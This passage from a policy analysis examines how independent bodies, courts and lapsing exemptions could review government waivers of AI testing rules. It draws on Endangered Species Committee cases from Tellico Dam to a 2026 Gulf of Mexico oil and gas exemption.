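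Much of the disagreement over deference is about the size of *a*. In extracts from their book *Terror in the Balance*, published in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), Posner and Vermeule argue that judges should stay out of the government's way in an emergency. They assume a government that makes no systematic errors and wants to maximize the welfare of everyone it governs. In the model, this means that *a* equals 1 and a reviewer has no bias to correct. Posner and Vermeule defend the assumption against the theories that officials panic, that majorities exploit minorities, and that emergency powers never recede. But an agency can have none of these problems and still have a low *a*, because it may count its own mission's gains in full and other people's losses only in part.

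The share can also be too high. Suppose officials expect so much blame for a software failure that a is 2. If V is 30, the exemption would leave the public 10 better off, but the agency counts the harm as 40 instead of 20 and never requests the exemption. An outside reviewer who sees only requests cannot correct that mistake.

Compensation would bring *a* closer to 1. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposes full payment to innocent people whom the government detains after a terrorist attack, partly for justice and partly for the practical effects. If the disaster agency had to pay for harm that the skipped tests would have prevented, it would have more reason to count that harm before signing, but only if the money came out of its own budget.

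### The case for an independent body

An independent body gets no credit when the rescue system succeeds, so it should weigh the possible harm more fully than the agency would. Ackerman admires a version of this idea in the Roman Republic. In a crisis the consuls, Rome's chief executives, could appoint a dictator but could not appoint themselves, so they had good reason to refuse unless the danger was real. Rome appointed about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none overstayed the six-month limit.

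A reviewer independent of the agency can still be biased toward refusal. The press will name the body that approved a fatal system, but it may never notice that a refusal slowed a rescue. If a reviewer counts all of the harm but only half of the benefit, then when V is 30 it compares a benefit of 15 with a harm of 20 and refuses an exemption that would have left the public 10 better off.

The harm from delay depends on whether approval comes before or after the use begins. Suppose risk and benefit accrue evenly over the 100 days. If the agency immediately starts using the bad exemption, where V is 10, and the independent body stops it on day 7, the public loses 7 percent of 10, or 0.7, instead of the full 10. If the agency has to wait 20 days for prior approval of the good exemption, where V is 30, the public gains 8 instead of 10.

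With these figures, after-the-fact approval does better unless more than about three in four requests are bad. But that assumes the after-the-fact reviewer takes 7 days and the prior reviewer takes 20. If both take 7, prior approval does better once more than half of the requests are bad. This suggests reserving prior approval for the agencies and types of system with the worst records.

The independent body will usually know less than the agency about the mission, and it depends on the agency for its facts. To address the same difficulty in legislative oversight of emergencies, Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, with complete and immediate access to documents, and let them decide how much to publish. An independent AI body would need similar access. It would also learn things no single agency knows. After reviewing twenty dispatch systems from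 around the government, it would have some idea how often untested ones fail. That failure rate is p, the number the disaster agency is least able to estimate.

Posner doubts that reviewers inside the executive can hold out against a president. His example is the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the president on what is lawful from within the Justice Department. If the office rejects a plan, the president may ignore it and stop asking for its advice, but if it approves plans too easily, it fails to warn the president about trouble ahead. In 2011 its head advised that keeping US forces engaged in Libya would violate the War Powers Act, a law that limits military action without Congress's consent, but President Obama relied on other officials who disagreed. Posner concludes that the office mostly enables presidents, who can publish its favorable opinions to reassure critics.

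This objection is strong against advisers but weaker against a body whose refusal binds the agency and whose members the agency cannot dismiss. Even so, a government that finds those members inconvenient can appoint friendlier successors or fund too few staff to examine requests. Capture can also happen without pressure, because a small staff that works with the same few agencies every week may gradually come to see requests as the agencies do.

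### The case for a court

A judge does not run the mission, normally hears both sides, and gives reasons that a higher court can check. How much these advantages matter depends on the court's role.

A court can review a waiver afterward only if someone sues. The family on the roof would have to discover that software ranked their street, connect its error to the skipped tests, and have a legal right to complain, which OMB's memorandum does not give them. If the agency has to ask a judge for permission first, as European police do for live facial recognition, nobody needs to sue. But the judge may then hear only from the agency or the police, with no opposing side to help find mistakes.

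The usual objection to letting courts decide is that judges lack expertise. Posner adds that judges often cannot get the facts, because the government fears leaks and withholds what it knows. In a reply quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the legal scholars Ganesh Sitaraman and Ingrid Wuerth reject the idea that courts should treat all national security cases differently. The objection is also weaker for some questions than for others. In Anthropic's lawsuit, Judge Lin did not need military training to find that nobody appeared to have considered a less intrusive measure. She would have had more trouble deciding whether an untested targeting aid had a 2 percent or a 5 percent chance of serious failure. Courts are therefore better at checking whether an agency considered the risk than at assessing the risk themselves.

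Judges also tend to defer to the government when the stakes are highest. Posner and Vermeule think they should, whenever it has "any rational basis" for its position, and say that courts have almost always deferred at the height of an emergency. Ackerman wants much stronger protection for liberty but sees the same pattern. He says judges are flexible during a crisis, criticize what they allowed once the crisis has passed, and then speak sternly about emergency powers until the next one. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld wartime measures against Japanese Americans, and Congress did not compensate the survivors until 1988. A correction that takes decades would be useless to people harmed by a 100-day exemption.

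Scholars disagree about what a judge should do if the law has no exception for emergencies. *Emergency Power and Two-Tiered Legality* (Bradley 2013) describes a strict view, that the ordinary law still binds the president, and an accommodation view, that courts should read the law more generously. On a third view, officials act outside the law. Ackerman discusses a version in which they openly admit this and risk punishment unless the public later approves, and he fears that open lawlessness would spread. An exemption clause spares the judge much of this difficulty, because the judge only has to ask whether the agency met the clause's terms. The judge is also less tempted to stretch the rule itself in a way that will affect later cases.

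### Where the model fails

The model's figures for review depend on risk and benefit accruing evenly over 100 days, which they do not do in a hurricane. The storm is four days away and will probably be over by day 7, so if a reviewer stopped the bad exemption on day 7, the public would still lose nearly all of the 10, not 0.7. Prior approval would do no better with the good exemption, because after a 20-day wait the gain would be close to zero instead of 8. A ruling would be useful only if it came within four days or before the season began.

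A similar problem arises when harm continues after the system stops. Suppose the rescue software sends residents' medical records to a vendor that should not have them. If the body halts the system on day 7, the vendor will still have the records. Late review is more useful for street rankings, because the agency can correct a bad one within the hour.

Secret facts also weaken review because the reviewer has to rely on the agency's figures. In the bad exemption, p was 0.05. If the command requested the exemption and reported p as 0.02, the expected harm would appear to be 8 against a benefit of 10, and even an impartial reviewer would approve. The command could report that figure without lying if it had tested the targeting aid only in good weather.

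Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose the agency grants every request and a reviewer rules on day 7, with the same chance of error on good exemptions as on bad ones. If half of the exemptions are good, the review helps as long as the reviewer is right more than half the time. But if nine in ten are good, the reviewer has to be right more than nine times in ten, because stopping a good exemption on day 7 loses 93 percent of its value. This is the most persuasive form of Posner and Vermeule's claim that intervention can make matters worse. The argument applies to an independent body as well as to a court. How strong it is depends on how good the agency's own decisions are, which nobody can tell if the agency keeps no record of how its exempted systems performed.

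### Exemptions that lapse

Ackerman's proposal limits how long any one decider holds the power. After an attack, the executive could act alone for a week if the legislature was in session, and for at most two weeks if it was not. The emergency would then end unless a simple majority of legislators voted to continue it for two or three months. The next two months would require 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. A president would have a reason to use the powers carefully from the start, knowing that he or she would soon need the opposition's votes.

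Ackerman borrowed partly from South Africa, where a simple majority of the National Assembly can approve a state of emergency but each three-month renewal needs 60 percent. He rejected Poland's approach, which allows one 60-day extension and then ends the emergency even if the danger remains, because he thought officials would then break the law.

There are good objections to Ackerman's design. He concedes that officials with ready-made emergency procedures may use them for moderate crises, but answers that terrorist attacks will come too often for courts to manage alone. Another objection is that at the 80 percent stage, just over a fifth of legislators could end an exemption everyone else thought essential, perhaps in return for an unrelated favor. The first votes would also restrain very little. Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, found that Congress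 handed the executive large new powers after both September 11 and the financial crisis of 2008. Ackerman expects the first vote to pass easily and relies on the later ones for restraint.

Congress could not vote on every untested dispatch system. The escalating majorities would matter little for a single storm, but they would matter for waivers that continue for years, such as those that OMB lets a chief AI officer reaffirm every year by the same procedure. An independent panel of ten could use a smaller version, requiring six votes to renew a waiver the first time, then seven and then eight for later renewals. The agency would find it harder each time to explain why it had not finished 100 days of tests.

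## What happened when a committee decided on endangered-species exemptions?

Congress created the Endangered Species Committee in 1978 to decide whether a federal project may go ahead even if it could wipe out a species. The committee has decided only three cases, apart from an exemption for oil and gas in the Gulf of Mexico that it granted in March 2026 on a defense secretary's finding. In those three cases, it refused one exemption and granted two. Congress overrode the refusal within eight months, and the agency that received the second exemption dropped its projects after environmental groups sued.

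### The duty and the dam

Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act of 1973 requires every federal agency to ensure that its actions are not likely to jeopardize the survival of a listed species or destroy its designated critical habitat. This includes actions the agency authorizes or funds, so private projects that need a federal permit are covered. The agency must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for most ocean species, the National Marine Fisheries Service. After formal consultation, the service issues a biological opinion on whether the project would jeopardize the species. If it would, the service must suggest any "reasonable and prudent alternatives" that would avoid the harm, such as a smaller project or work in a different season.

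An agency that wants to build a project does not make the final judgment on how dangerous the project is, whereas under OMB's memorandum a civilian agency tests its own AI.

An earlier law, passed in 1966, required agencies to protect endangered species only as far as was practicable and consistent with their primary purposes, which amounted to a permanent exemption for mission need. Bills introduced in 1973 kept similar wording. A Sierra Club witness warned that agencies could take it to mean their other purposes would always prevail, and Congress left the wording out of the final act.

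The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, was by then building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River. In August 1973 a University of Tennessee zoologist discovered the snail darter, a three-inch fish, in the stretch of river the reservoir would flood. The fish apparently lived nowhere else. The Interior Department listed it as endangered in 1975, and opponents of the dam sued the next year. The trial judge agreed that the dam would probably jeopardize the fish but refused to stop a project that was about 80 percent complete.

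In June 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court stopped the dam by six votes to three, although Congress had spent more than $100 million on it. The majority wrote that the language of section 7 "admits of no exception". TVA argued that Congress had kept paying for the dam after learning about the fish, and congressional committees had written that the act did not block the project. The Court replied that budget votes do not repeal another law by implication. The appeals court, whose ruling the justices upheld, had described judges as "ill-equipped" to calculate how much spending makes a dam worth more than a species. Both courts enforced the rule and left any balancing to Congress.

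### How the committee decides

Congress responded that autumn by giving the balancing to a committee, soon nicknamed the "God Squad". President Carter signed the law although he thought it unnecessary and the Interior Department had urged a veto. The committee has seven votes. Six belong to the Secretaries of the Interior, Agriculture and the Army, the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and the chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers. The seventh belongs to the affected state, whose member the president appoints after considering the governor's recommendations. If several states are affected, their members share the vote.

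Under the statute, reproduced in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 7. Interagency Cooperation*, only the federal agency, the governor of the state where the project would be, or a company seeking a federal permit or license can apply for an exemption. They can apply only after consultation has ended with a finding of jeopardy.

The Secretary of the Interior, or of Commerce for marine species, screens the application within 20 days. The Secretary must reject it unless the agency and the applicant consulted in good faith, made a reasonable effort to consider alternatives, completed any required biological assessment, and made no irreversible commitment of resources that would rule out the alternatives. This last condition keeps an agency from building most of a dam after consultation begins and then arguing that stopping would be wasteful. Under a similar screen, the disaster agency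 would have to explain why it had not started its 100 days of testing sooner.

If the application passes, an administrative law judge holds a public hearing, and within 140 days the Secretary sends the committee a report on the alternatives, the public interest and possible safeguards. The committee then has 30 days. To grant an exemption, at least five members must vote for it in person and find that:

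- no reasonable and prudent alternative exists;
- the benefits of the project clearly outweigh those of alternatives that would conserve the species, and the project is in the public interest;
- the project is of regional or national significance;
- neither the agency nor the applicant made a prohibited commitment of resources.

The second test compares the project with other ways of using the money or land, so the committee does not have to put a price on the species. OMB lets a chief AI officer waive an AI rule because it impedes critical operations, without making such a comparison or showing that the agency had no other way to do the work.

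The committee must also order measures to reduce the harm, such as buying habitat or breeding the species in captivity. The applicant pays for these measures and reports on them every year until they are complete. All the committee's meetings and records must be open to the public, and anyone can ask a federal appeals court to review a decision within 90 days. But an exemption is normally permanent, and can be reopened only if the project would drive to extinction a species that the earlier studies overlooked.

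The deadlines from application to decision add up to 190 days, so the disaster agency could finish its tests before the committee answered. Congress and the regulators made separate rules for emergencies. In a declared disaster area, the president alone can make the findings needed to repair or replace a public facility, though no president has used this power. *When National Security Meets Endangered Species* (Kranz, 2026) notes that regulations also let agencies respond to some emergencies first and complete formal consultation afterward.

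### Tellico and Grayrocks

Congress sent two dams straight to the new committee, skipping the screening stage and the test of regional or national significance. If the committee had not decided within 90 days, both dams would have received automatic exemptions. It voted on them on January 23, 1979.

The committee's staff estimated that completing Tellico would bring benefits of $6.5 million a year and cost $7.2 million, even without counting most of the money already spent. The main alternative, removing the earthen part of the dam and developing the valley around a free-flowing river, would bring $5.1 million and cost $6.2 million. The dam's estimated net loss was therefore about $400,000 a year smaller. But these figures left out the value of the fish and of more than 200 archaeological sites, and TVA could also have sold the land. In a transcript published by the Department of the Interior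 (1979), the economist Charles Schultze told the other members that the dam was 95 percent complete and that finishing it still "doesn't pay". He could not see how anyone could find that its benefits clearly outweighed the alternative's.

All seven members voted to refuse the exemption, including Tennessee's representative, although the state's whole congressional delegation wanted the dam. The refusal depended largely on the requirement that the dam's benefits "clearly" outweigh those of the alternatives. If the committee had only had to pick the option with the better measured return, it would have narrowly chosen the dam.

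The case also casts doubt on the deploying agency's account of its own need. TVA had proposed the dam for years, and it developed a serious alternative only when it could no longer proceed without outside permission. Before the Supreme Court ruling, it consistently maintained that the only alternative was to move the fish to another river. Afterward it studied the river plan and produced a report that a staff economist called "surprisingly well developed". When the committee met, TVA made no recommendation between the dam and the river plan.

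Congress overrode the refusal in 1979, although a legal comment published that year, *The 1978 Amendments to the Endangered Species Act*, had predicted little congressional support for reopening the fight. In June, Representative John Duncan of Tennessee added an exemption for Tellico to a spending bill, and the House accepted it by voice vote with little discussion. The Senate removed the exemption in July by 53 votes to 45, then accepted it in September by 48 to 44. Carter signed the bill with regret, and workers closed the dam's gates in November. The snail darter disappeared from that stretch of river, but biologists found small populations at nine places in the region, so the Fish and Wildlife Service moved it from endangered to threatened in 1984.

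Grayrocks, a dam in Wyoming, would have stored cooling water for a coal-fired power plant and reduced the flow of the Platte River nearly 300 miles downstream, where whooping cranes rest during migration. Only about 115 of the birds were left in the wild. Nebraska and environmental groups had won a court order against the dam. In December 1978 the parties settled, and the dam's owners agreed to limit their use of water and pay $7.5 million into a trust fund for the cranes' habitat.

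The committee voted unanimously for an exemption on condition that the owners carried out these measures. According to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979), the condition applied regardless of what happened to the settlement. The committee's involvement helped the cranes, because an automatic exemption would have come with no conditions. But the exemption did not clearly meet the first test. The staff pointed out that the settled version of the dam could count as a reasonable alternative, which would have been grounds to refuse, but they also warned that a refusal might void the settlement.

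Neither vote shows how the committee would weigh a species' extinction against a project worth building, because Tellico Dam was a poor investment and the parties had already settled their dispute over Grayrocks Dam.

### The Oregon timber sales

The committee faced its only hard choice 13 years later. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) planned logging sales in Oregon, and the Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that 52 of them would jeopardize the northern spotted owl. BLM applied to exempt 44. According to Kranz, the Secretary of the Interior judged 31 of these unsuitable, and in May 1992 the committee exempted the other 13 by a split vote.

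The process took more than seven months, and the government announced each stage publicly. It published a summary of BLM's application, the questions for the hearing and instructions for obtaining the Secretary's report. But days before the vote, two news agencies reported that the White House had summoned at least three members and pressed them to vote for the exemption. A lawyer for the environmental groups told the court that his own sources had confirmed this. He said they had also told him that the pressure might have changed at least one vote, and that White House staff had commented on drafts of part of the decision. Since an exemption needs five of seven votes, one changed vote could have decided the outcome. The committee neither admitted nor denied the contacts.

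The groups challenged the exemption in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and asked for permission to investigate. Judge Reinhardt's opinion for the court in *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993) depended on a federal law that forbids private contacts about the merits of a dispute that an agency decides on a formal record after a hearing. The government argued that the president was not an "interested person" outside the committee, because its members were his subordinates. It added that applying the ban to him would unconstitutionally interfere with his power to supervise them.

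Reinhardt rejected both arguments. He wrote that Congress had given the decision to the committee, not the president, and had designed the committee to work like a court. The public's right to attend meetings and read the records would mean little if members could base their decisions on private conversations. In his view, no private message is more likely to sway an agency than one from the president or his staff.

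The court ordered the committee to hold a hearing before an administrative law judge to find out what contacts had taken place and what effect they had, but it did not cancel the exemption. BLM then withdrew the 13 sales, so the court never ruled on whether the exemption was lawful. A court order had already blocked the sales while the case was pending, and apparently no logging went ahead under the exemption.

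### How independent was the committee?

The committee that refused to exempt TVA's dam was independent of TVA, which could not dismiss or direct the committee's members. The separation was weaker in the other two cases. The Agriculture Secretary proposed the Grayrocks exemption, although an agency in his department had guaranteed loans for the project. The Army Secretary also voted on it, and the Army Corps of Engineers had issued one of the project's permits. In the timber case, the Interior Secretary screened the application, oversaw the hearing, wrote the report and chaired the committee. His department included both BLM, the applicant, and the Fish and Wildlife Service, which had opposed the sales.

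The president appoints the federal members and can generally dismiss them, so none was independent of him. Reinhardt's ruling restricts private lobbying on a pending application, but a president can still appoint people who share his views. The results are consistent with presidential influence, though two cases can't prove it. Carter asked members to be "exceedingly cautious" about exemptions, and they refused Tellico. In 1992, if the reports were right, the White House wanted an exemption and got one.

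The committee's procedure may have restrained presidents more than its membership did. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the committee to meet at least quarterly and to review applications quickly. Kranz reports that more than a year later it had not met because nobody had applied. A president can call a meeting, but under the ordinary rules the members have nothing to decide until an eligible applicant has gone through consultation and received a finding of jeopardy.

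### Why were exemptions so rare?

Only six projects have led to an ordinary application. The committee decided three of them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Endangered Species Act* (2007) lists the other three, which the applicants withdrew: a refinery planned by the Pittston Company, a docking area for a grain and barge company, and a request from a river authority.

Alternatives found in consultation explain most of this. Interior Secretary Cecil Andrus told the 1979 meeting that agencies had consulted under the act more than 5,000 times and had resolved every case except one or possibly two. Almost all of those consultations came before the committee existed, so its strict tests and high costs cannot have caused the result. But a finding of jeopardy was then close to final, which gave agencies a strong reason to redesign their projects. Later, agencies could apply for an exemption,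 but the process was hard enough that redesign was usually still easier.

The tests probably discouraged many of the remaining applicants. When the service finds jeopardy, it normally proposes an alternative, and an applicant must persuade five committee members that this alternative is unreasonable. There is no direct evidence of how many agencies gave up for this reason, because an agency that never applies leaves no record.

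The Congressional Research Service report *Endangered Species Act (ESA)* notes that applicants for an exemption may have to pay for protective measures for the life of the project. An exemption covers only the project, so the government must still help the species recover elsewhere. If a governor won an exemption for one dam, other projects in the state might face closer scrutiny. The dam would also still have to comply with every other environmental law.

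The same report suggests that few people want to side publicly with extinction. This is plausible, but publicity did not stop BLM from applying or prevent the alleged private pressure on the vote. It helped most clearly afterward, when the legal duty to keep an open record gave the environmental groups grounds to challenge the White House contacts.

EPA refused Pittston a permit for a refinery planned for the coast of Maine because it would jeopardize bald eagles. Pittston sought an exemption but argued that its own evidence showed no real conflict with the eagles. Under the rules at the time, winning that argument would have made it ineligible for an exemption. It apparently wanted a forum in which to dispute the biology, since a private company had no right to take part in the consultation. A body that decides AI exemptions would probably receive similar requests from vendors who think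 a test result is wrong, and it would need a way to separate them from claims of urgent need.

The small number of exemptions also understates how often projects escaped the rule. Congress exempted the Tellico Dam through a spending bill after the committee refused to, and it has written special terms for other activities as well. Similarly, only one waiver of OMB's AI rules is known, but civilian agencies can also avoid those rules by reclassifying a system themselves. TVA, by contrast, could not avoid section 7 by declaring its dam harmless to the fish once formal consultation had begun.

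## What happened when a defense secretary's finding settled the matter?

On March 31, 2026, the Endangered Species Committee exempted all federally regulated oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico from the Endangered Species Act. It acted 18 days after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that national security required the exemption. The main threat he described was that lawsuits might stop the drilling, although none had. No court appears to have ruled on whether the exemption is lawful.

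### The power and its first use

Under section 7(j) of the act, the committee "shall" exempt any action by a federal agency once the Secretary of Defense makes a national security finding, a formal statement that national security requires the exemption. Congress did not define national security or say what evidence the Secretary needs. No Secretary had made such a finding before 2026.

The idea seems to have come from the Interior Department, whose two offshore bureaus run the federal oil and gas program in the Gulf. NRDC, an environmental group, is suing over the exemption. According to its *First Amended Complaint for Vacatur and Declaratory Relief* (2026), Interior's top lawyer emailed the Defense Department's general counsel on January 26. He was worried about a lawsuit in Maryland over the program's effects on endangered species. NRDC says he also advised the Defense Department on the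 reasoning for the finding.

Hegseth signed the finding on March 13. Three days later Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, the committee's chairman, announced a meeting but did not say that national security was the basis for it. Kranz noted that no application was pending. The government disclosed the national security basis on March 25, in its reply to a lawsuit seeking to stop the meeting.

The meeting lasted 17 minutes, according to NRDC. Hegseth spoke first, and the six federal members then voted unanimously for the exemption. Nobody represented the Gulf states. Three members said the committee had no choice once it received the finding, though all three also agreed with Hegseth. The department put the finding online only after the vote. In 1992, by contrast, the committee took more than seven months to exempt 13 timber sales in Oregon.

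The Endangered Species Committee (2026) concluded that none of the act's usual application requirements or tests apply when the Secretary makes this finding. It also saw no need to order measures to reduce the harm. The act's text supports the first conclusion fairly well, because Congress wrote that the committee must grant the exemption "notwithstanding any other provision" of the act. But the Center for Biological Diversity's *Amended Complaint* (2026), in the first lawsuit, disputes that a Secretary can waive the committee's procedures by invoking the words "national security". The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee ("God Squad") Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) notes that the wording leaves unclear whether the committee must still follow its full process.

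### What the exemption covers

The committee exempted everything that the National Marine Fisheries Service had reviewed in a 2025 biological opinion and the Fish and Wildlife Service had reviewed in 2018 and 2025, without listing any wells or projects. That includes all current leases and new ones issued through about 2029, from first exploration to the removal of old platforms. NRDC counts more than 2,000 active leases on over 11 million acres.

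The committee set no end date, and the exemption lasts as long as the activities do. The fisheries service assumed that each lease would run for 40 years, so companies could still be drilling under the exemption in the late 2060s. Hegseth cited a war that had begun only weeks earlier, but the exemption does not depend on the war continuing.

The species most at risk is the Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf. The most recent official estimate, from 2022, was 51 whales. In its 2025 opinion, the fisheries service concluded that the oil and gas program would probably jeopardize the whale's survival, mainly because ships might hit the animals. But it proposed a way for drilling to continue. The bureaus would set up real-time reporting of whale sightings, ships would respond to the reports, and experts would develop better ways to avoid collisions. The companies had followed the opinion's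 measures until then, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Because the service had already found a reasonable alternative, the drilling program would probably have failed the committee's ordinary tests.

It is unclear how much of the whale's protection survives. The committee ordered that the protective measures in the "covered agency action" must continue. The Congressional Research Service reads these as the measures the bureaus had adopted before they consulted the wildlife agencies. The measures against ship strikes came out of that consultation, so the order may not cover them. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* (2026) questions whether and how anyone could enforce them under the Endangered Species Act. The Marine Mammal Protection Act still protects the whale, and no committee can set that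 law aside.

### The threat Hegseth described

In findings that run to 103 numbered paragraphs (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth argued mainly that a court might cancel the biological opinions. The offshore bureaus review about 6,000 applications a year, and without the opinions they would have to halt approvals or check the effects on wildlife case by case. Companies would also lose their protection from penalties for harming a listed animal. He expected drilling to stop throughout the Gulf, which produces about two million barrels of oil a day, or 15 percent of the country's crude.

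Hegseth cited government economists' estimates that losing this oil would push the world price 19 to 24 percent above its forecast for 2027, and jet fuel 28 to 37 percent. He also said that seven Gulf refineries supply fuel to 85 military bases, and that Russia and Iran would earn more from their own exports if the oil were lost. When he addressed the committee, Iran was blocking the Strait of Hormuz, a main shipping route for oil. He said this showed why domestic production was "a national security imperative" (Greene, 2026, *Meet the 'God Squad,' the Powerful Endangered Species Panel*).

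He also had reason to take the threat of a lawsuit seriously. In August 2024 a federal court in Maryland canceled the previous opinion, partly because the fisheries service had underestimated the risk of oil spills. The service issued a replacement in May 2025, one day before the cancellation took effect, and the same environmental groups challenged it in the same court within hours.

But this history also weakens his case. The Maryland judge had delayed the cancellation, then extended the delay, to give the service time to write a new opinion, and drilling never stopped. In January 2026 a Louisiana court ruled that parts of the new opinion protected the whale too much, but left the opinion in force while the service revised it. Hegseth mentioned both decisions but did not estimate how likely the next judge was to stop production.

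Hegseth's omission of a probability matters, because a 20 percent price rise justifies much more if its probability is 50 percent than if it is 1 percent. He wrote that he did not need to wait to see whether the act would block drilling, and he was right that governments may act before a harm occurs. The disaster agency does so when it prepares for a storm, but it bases its preparations on a forecast.

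Hegseth gave two further reasons and said each would be enough alone. One was that judges might order something less than cancellation, such as a new opinion by a deadline, which would take up the bureaus' staff time. The other was that uncertainty was "beginning to chill" investment. The Harvard program found that his evidence for this effect came from one trade press article and one company's statement in a lawsuit. The same reasons could justify exempting any important industry, because almost any law that people can enforce in court creates uncertainty and takes up officials' time. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress may want to consider whether officials could extend the approach to water projects or fishing.

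Critics replied that the act was not holding anything up. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that later sued, wrote in *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* that the act had not led to the denial of a single permit in the Gulf or the rejection of any development plan. NRDC pointed out that offshore oil production reached a record of 714 million barrels in 2025. Hours before the vote, President Trump told countries short of jet fuel to buy it from the United States because "we have plenty". These facts show that the act had not held production back, but they are weaker evidence of what a court might do in 2027.

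The two sides also disagreed about what the lawsuits were for. *Trump officials focus on litigation in endangered species exemption* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that environmental groups said they wanted better precautions, not a shutdown. Hegseth wrote that at least some of them had asked courts to cancel the opinions. Both may be true, since a group can ask for cancellation to get a better opinion and expect the judge to delay the cancellation, as a judge did in 2024.

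NRDC also argues that national security was a pretext. In December 2025 the administration had cited national security to pause large offshore wind projects that would have added to the domestic energy supply. The contrast is a fair reason for suspicion, but wind projects do not supply jet fuel, and offshore turbines might conceivably raise a separate military concern.

Nobody tested any of this before the vote. NRDC sees no sign that the military's fuel and transport offices warned Hegseth of a shortage, while Hegseth wrote that his staff had coordinated with the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the military's fuel. The government published memos from the Energy Department and its statistics office, but nothing from that agency. Hegseth also wrote that Canada and Mexico could supply another 125,000 barrels a day and that the national oil reserve could supply 625,000, but he gave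 the combined total as 625,000, less than a third of what the Gulf produces. The two figures add up to 750,000, more than a third. An opposing lawyer at a hearing would have asked about the discrepancy, though there may be a technical explanation, and most of the Gulf's oil would be missing either way.

A hearing might also have raised a narrower option, in which the committee granted an exemption that took effect only if a court canceled an opinion and refused to delay the cancellation. This would have dealt with what Hegseth called the most acute threat and kept the whale's protections in place unless that happened. It would not have removed the smaller burdens of litigation, but those are much harder to describe as national security concerns.

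The defense secretary's finding did not add much independent scrutiny. The Defense Department was formally an outsider because it does not run the drilling program, but the department that does had raised the problem, helped with the reasoning and supplied the committee's chairman.

### Where the lawsuits stand

The Center for Biological Diversity filed the first suit before the vote, asking a federal district court in Washington to stop the meeting. Judge Rudolph Contreras refused on March 27. He thought the court probably lacked the power to hear the case, and that calling a meeting was not a final decision that anyone could challenge.

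After the vote, the number of cases grew quickly. Bloomberg Law's *‘God Squad’ Species Case Filed in the Wrong Court, DOJ Argues* (2026) reported eight in mid-May. Three were in the Washington district court, four in the Fifth Circuit (the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi), and one in the Eleventh Circuit.

Most of the argument so far has been about which court should decide. Under the act, challenges to the committee's decisions under section 7(h), its ordinary exemption power, go straight to an appeals court. The government argues that the Gulf exemption is such a decision and that the district court must dismiss the suits before it. But the committee concluded that the tests in section 7(h) did not apply. NRDC answers that the committee did not act under section 7(h) because it skipped that section's procedures, so the district court can review the exemption like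 any other agency decision. The government's position is possible, because section 7(j) could remove the tests without changing the route to court, but it would let the committee use only the part of section 7(h) that suits it.

The parties also contested which appeals court would hear the case. NRDC filed in the D.C. Circuit on April 3. When challengers file in more than one appeals court within ten days, a random draw decides which court hears all the cases. On April 13, the last day, the American Energy Association, an industry group, filed its *Petition for Review* (2026) in the Fifth Circuit. It gave no reason for objecting to an exemption that benefits the oil industry. The draw sent the cases to the Fifth Circuit, and the association then sided with the government against moving them back. The association seems to have cared more about which court would hear the case than about overturning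 the exemption. An offshore oil company that had filed in the Eleventh Circuit withdrew its petition in May.

NRDC and other groups argued that the association had filed too late, counting from March 31, when the committee signed its order. On June 5, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration of Consolidation Order* (2026) rejected this argument and kept the appeals in the Fifth Circuit. The panel, a group of federal judges who assign related cases, called the question "something of a close call" but counted from April 3, when the government published the order in the Federal Register.

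Meanwhile the exemption ended the Maryland lawsuit that had worried Interior's lawyer. Judge Deborah Boardman dismissed it in late June as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to resolve. *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis after ‘God Squad’* (Farah, 2026) dates the ruling to June 24, and *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas* (Noe, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) dates it to June 25. Boardman ruled from the bench and had not publicly explained her reasons when the two articles were written. She did not decide whether the 2025 opinion or Hegseth's finding was lawful.

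The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Center For Biological Diversity v. Burgum* (2026) shows no ruling as of October 24 on the government's request to dismiss the lead Washington case, though both sides finished their written arguments in June. On November 20, WORLD's *Court kills fourth lawsuit challenging Gulf oil drilling* (2026) reported another defeat for opponents of drilling. It is unclear whether that suit challenged the exemption itself or an earlier decision that the exemption superseded.

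The exemption has not given the oil companies the certainty Hegseth wanted for them either. Noe and colleagues, lawyers who advise offshore operators, warn that if a court strikes down the exemption, the old requirements could return and might affect decisions companies had already made. They advise companies to check that their activities fall within the exemption before relying on it.

### Exemptions by email under the Clean Air Act

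President Trump had used a similar power a year earlier. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act limits hazardous air pollutants such as mercury and benzene. Under section 112(i)(4), the president may exempt a plant from one of these limits if he determines that the technology to meet it is not available and that an exemption is in the country's national security interests. An exemption can last up to two years, and the president can extend it repeatedly, by up to two years at a time. He must report each exemption and extension to Congress.

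In March 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up an email address where companies could ask for these exemptions. It listed nine recent pollution rules and gave companies until the end of the month. In April Trump exempted nearly 70 coal-fired power plants from a tightened rule on mercury and other toxic emissions. In July he added chemical plants, iron ore processors and facilities that sterilize medical equipment. He added other industries later in the year, and the total passed 150 plants.

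The two-year limit gave less protection than it seems to. The coal plants did not have to meet the tightened rule until July 2027, so Trump started their two years then. In April 2025 he was therefore determining that technology would be unavailable until July 2029. EPA had found only a year earlier that most coal plants already met the rule's stricter limit on particles.

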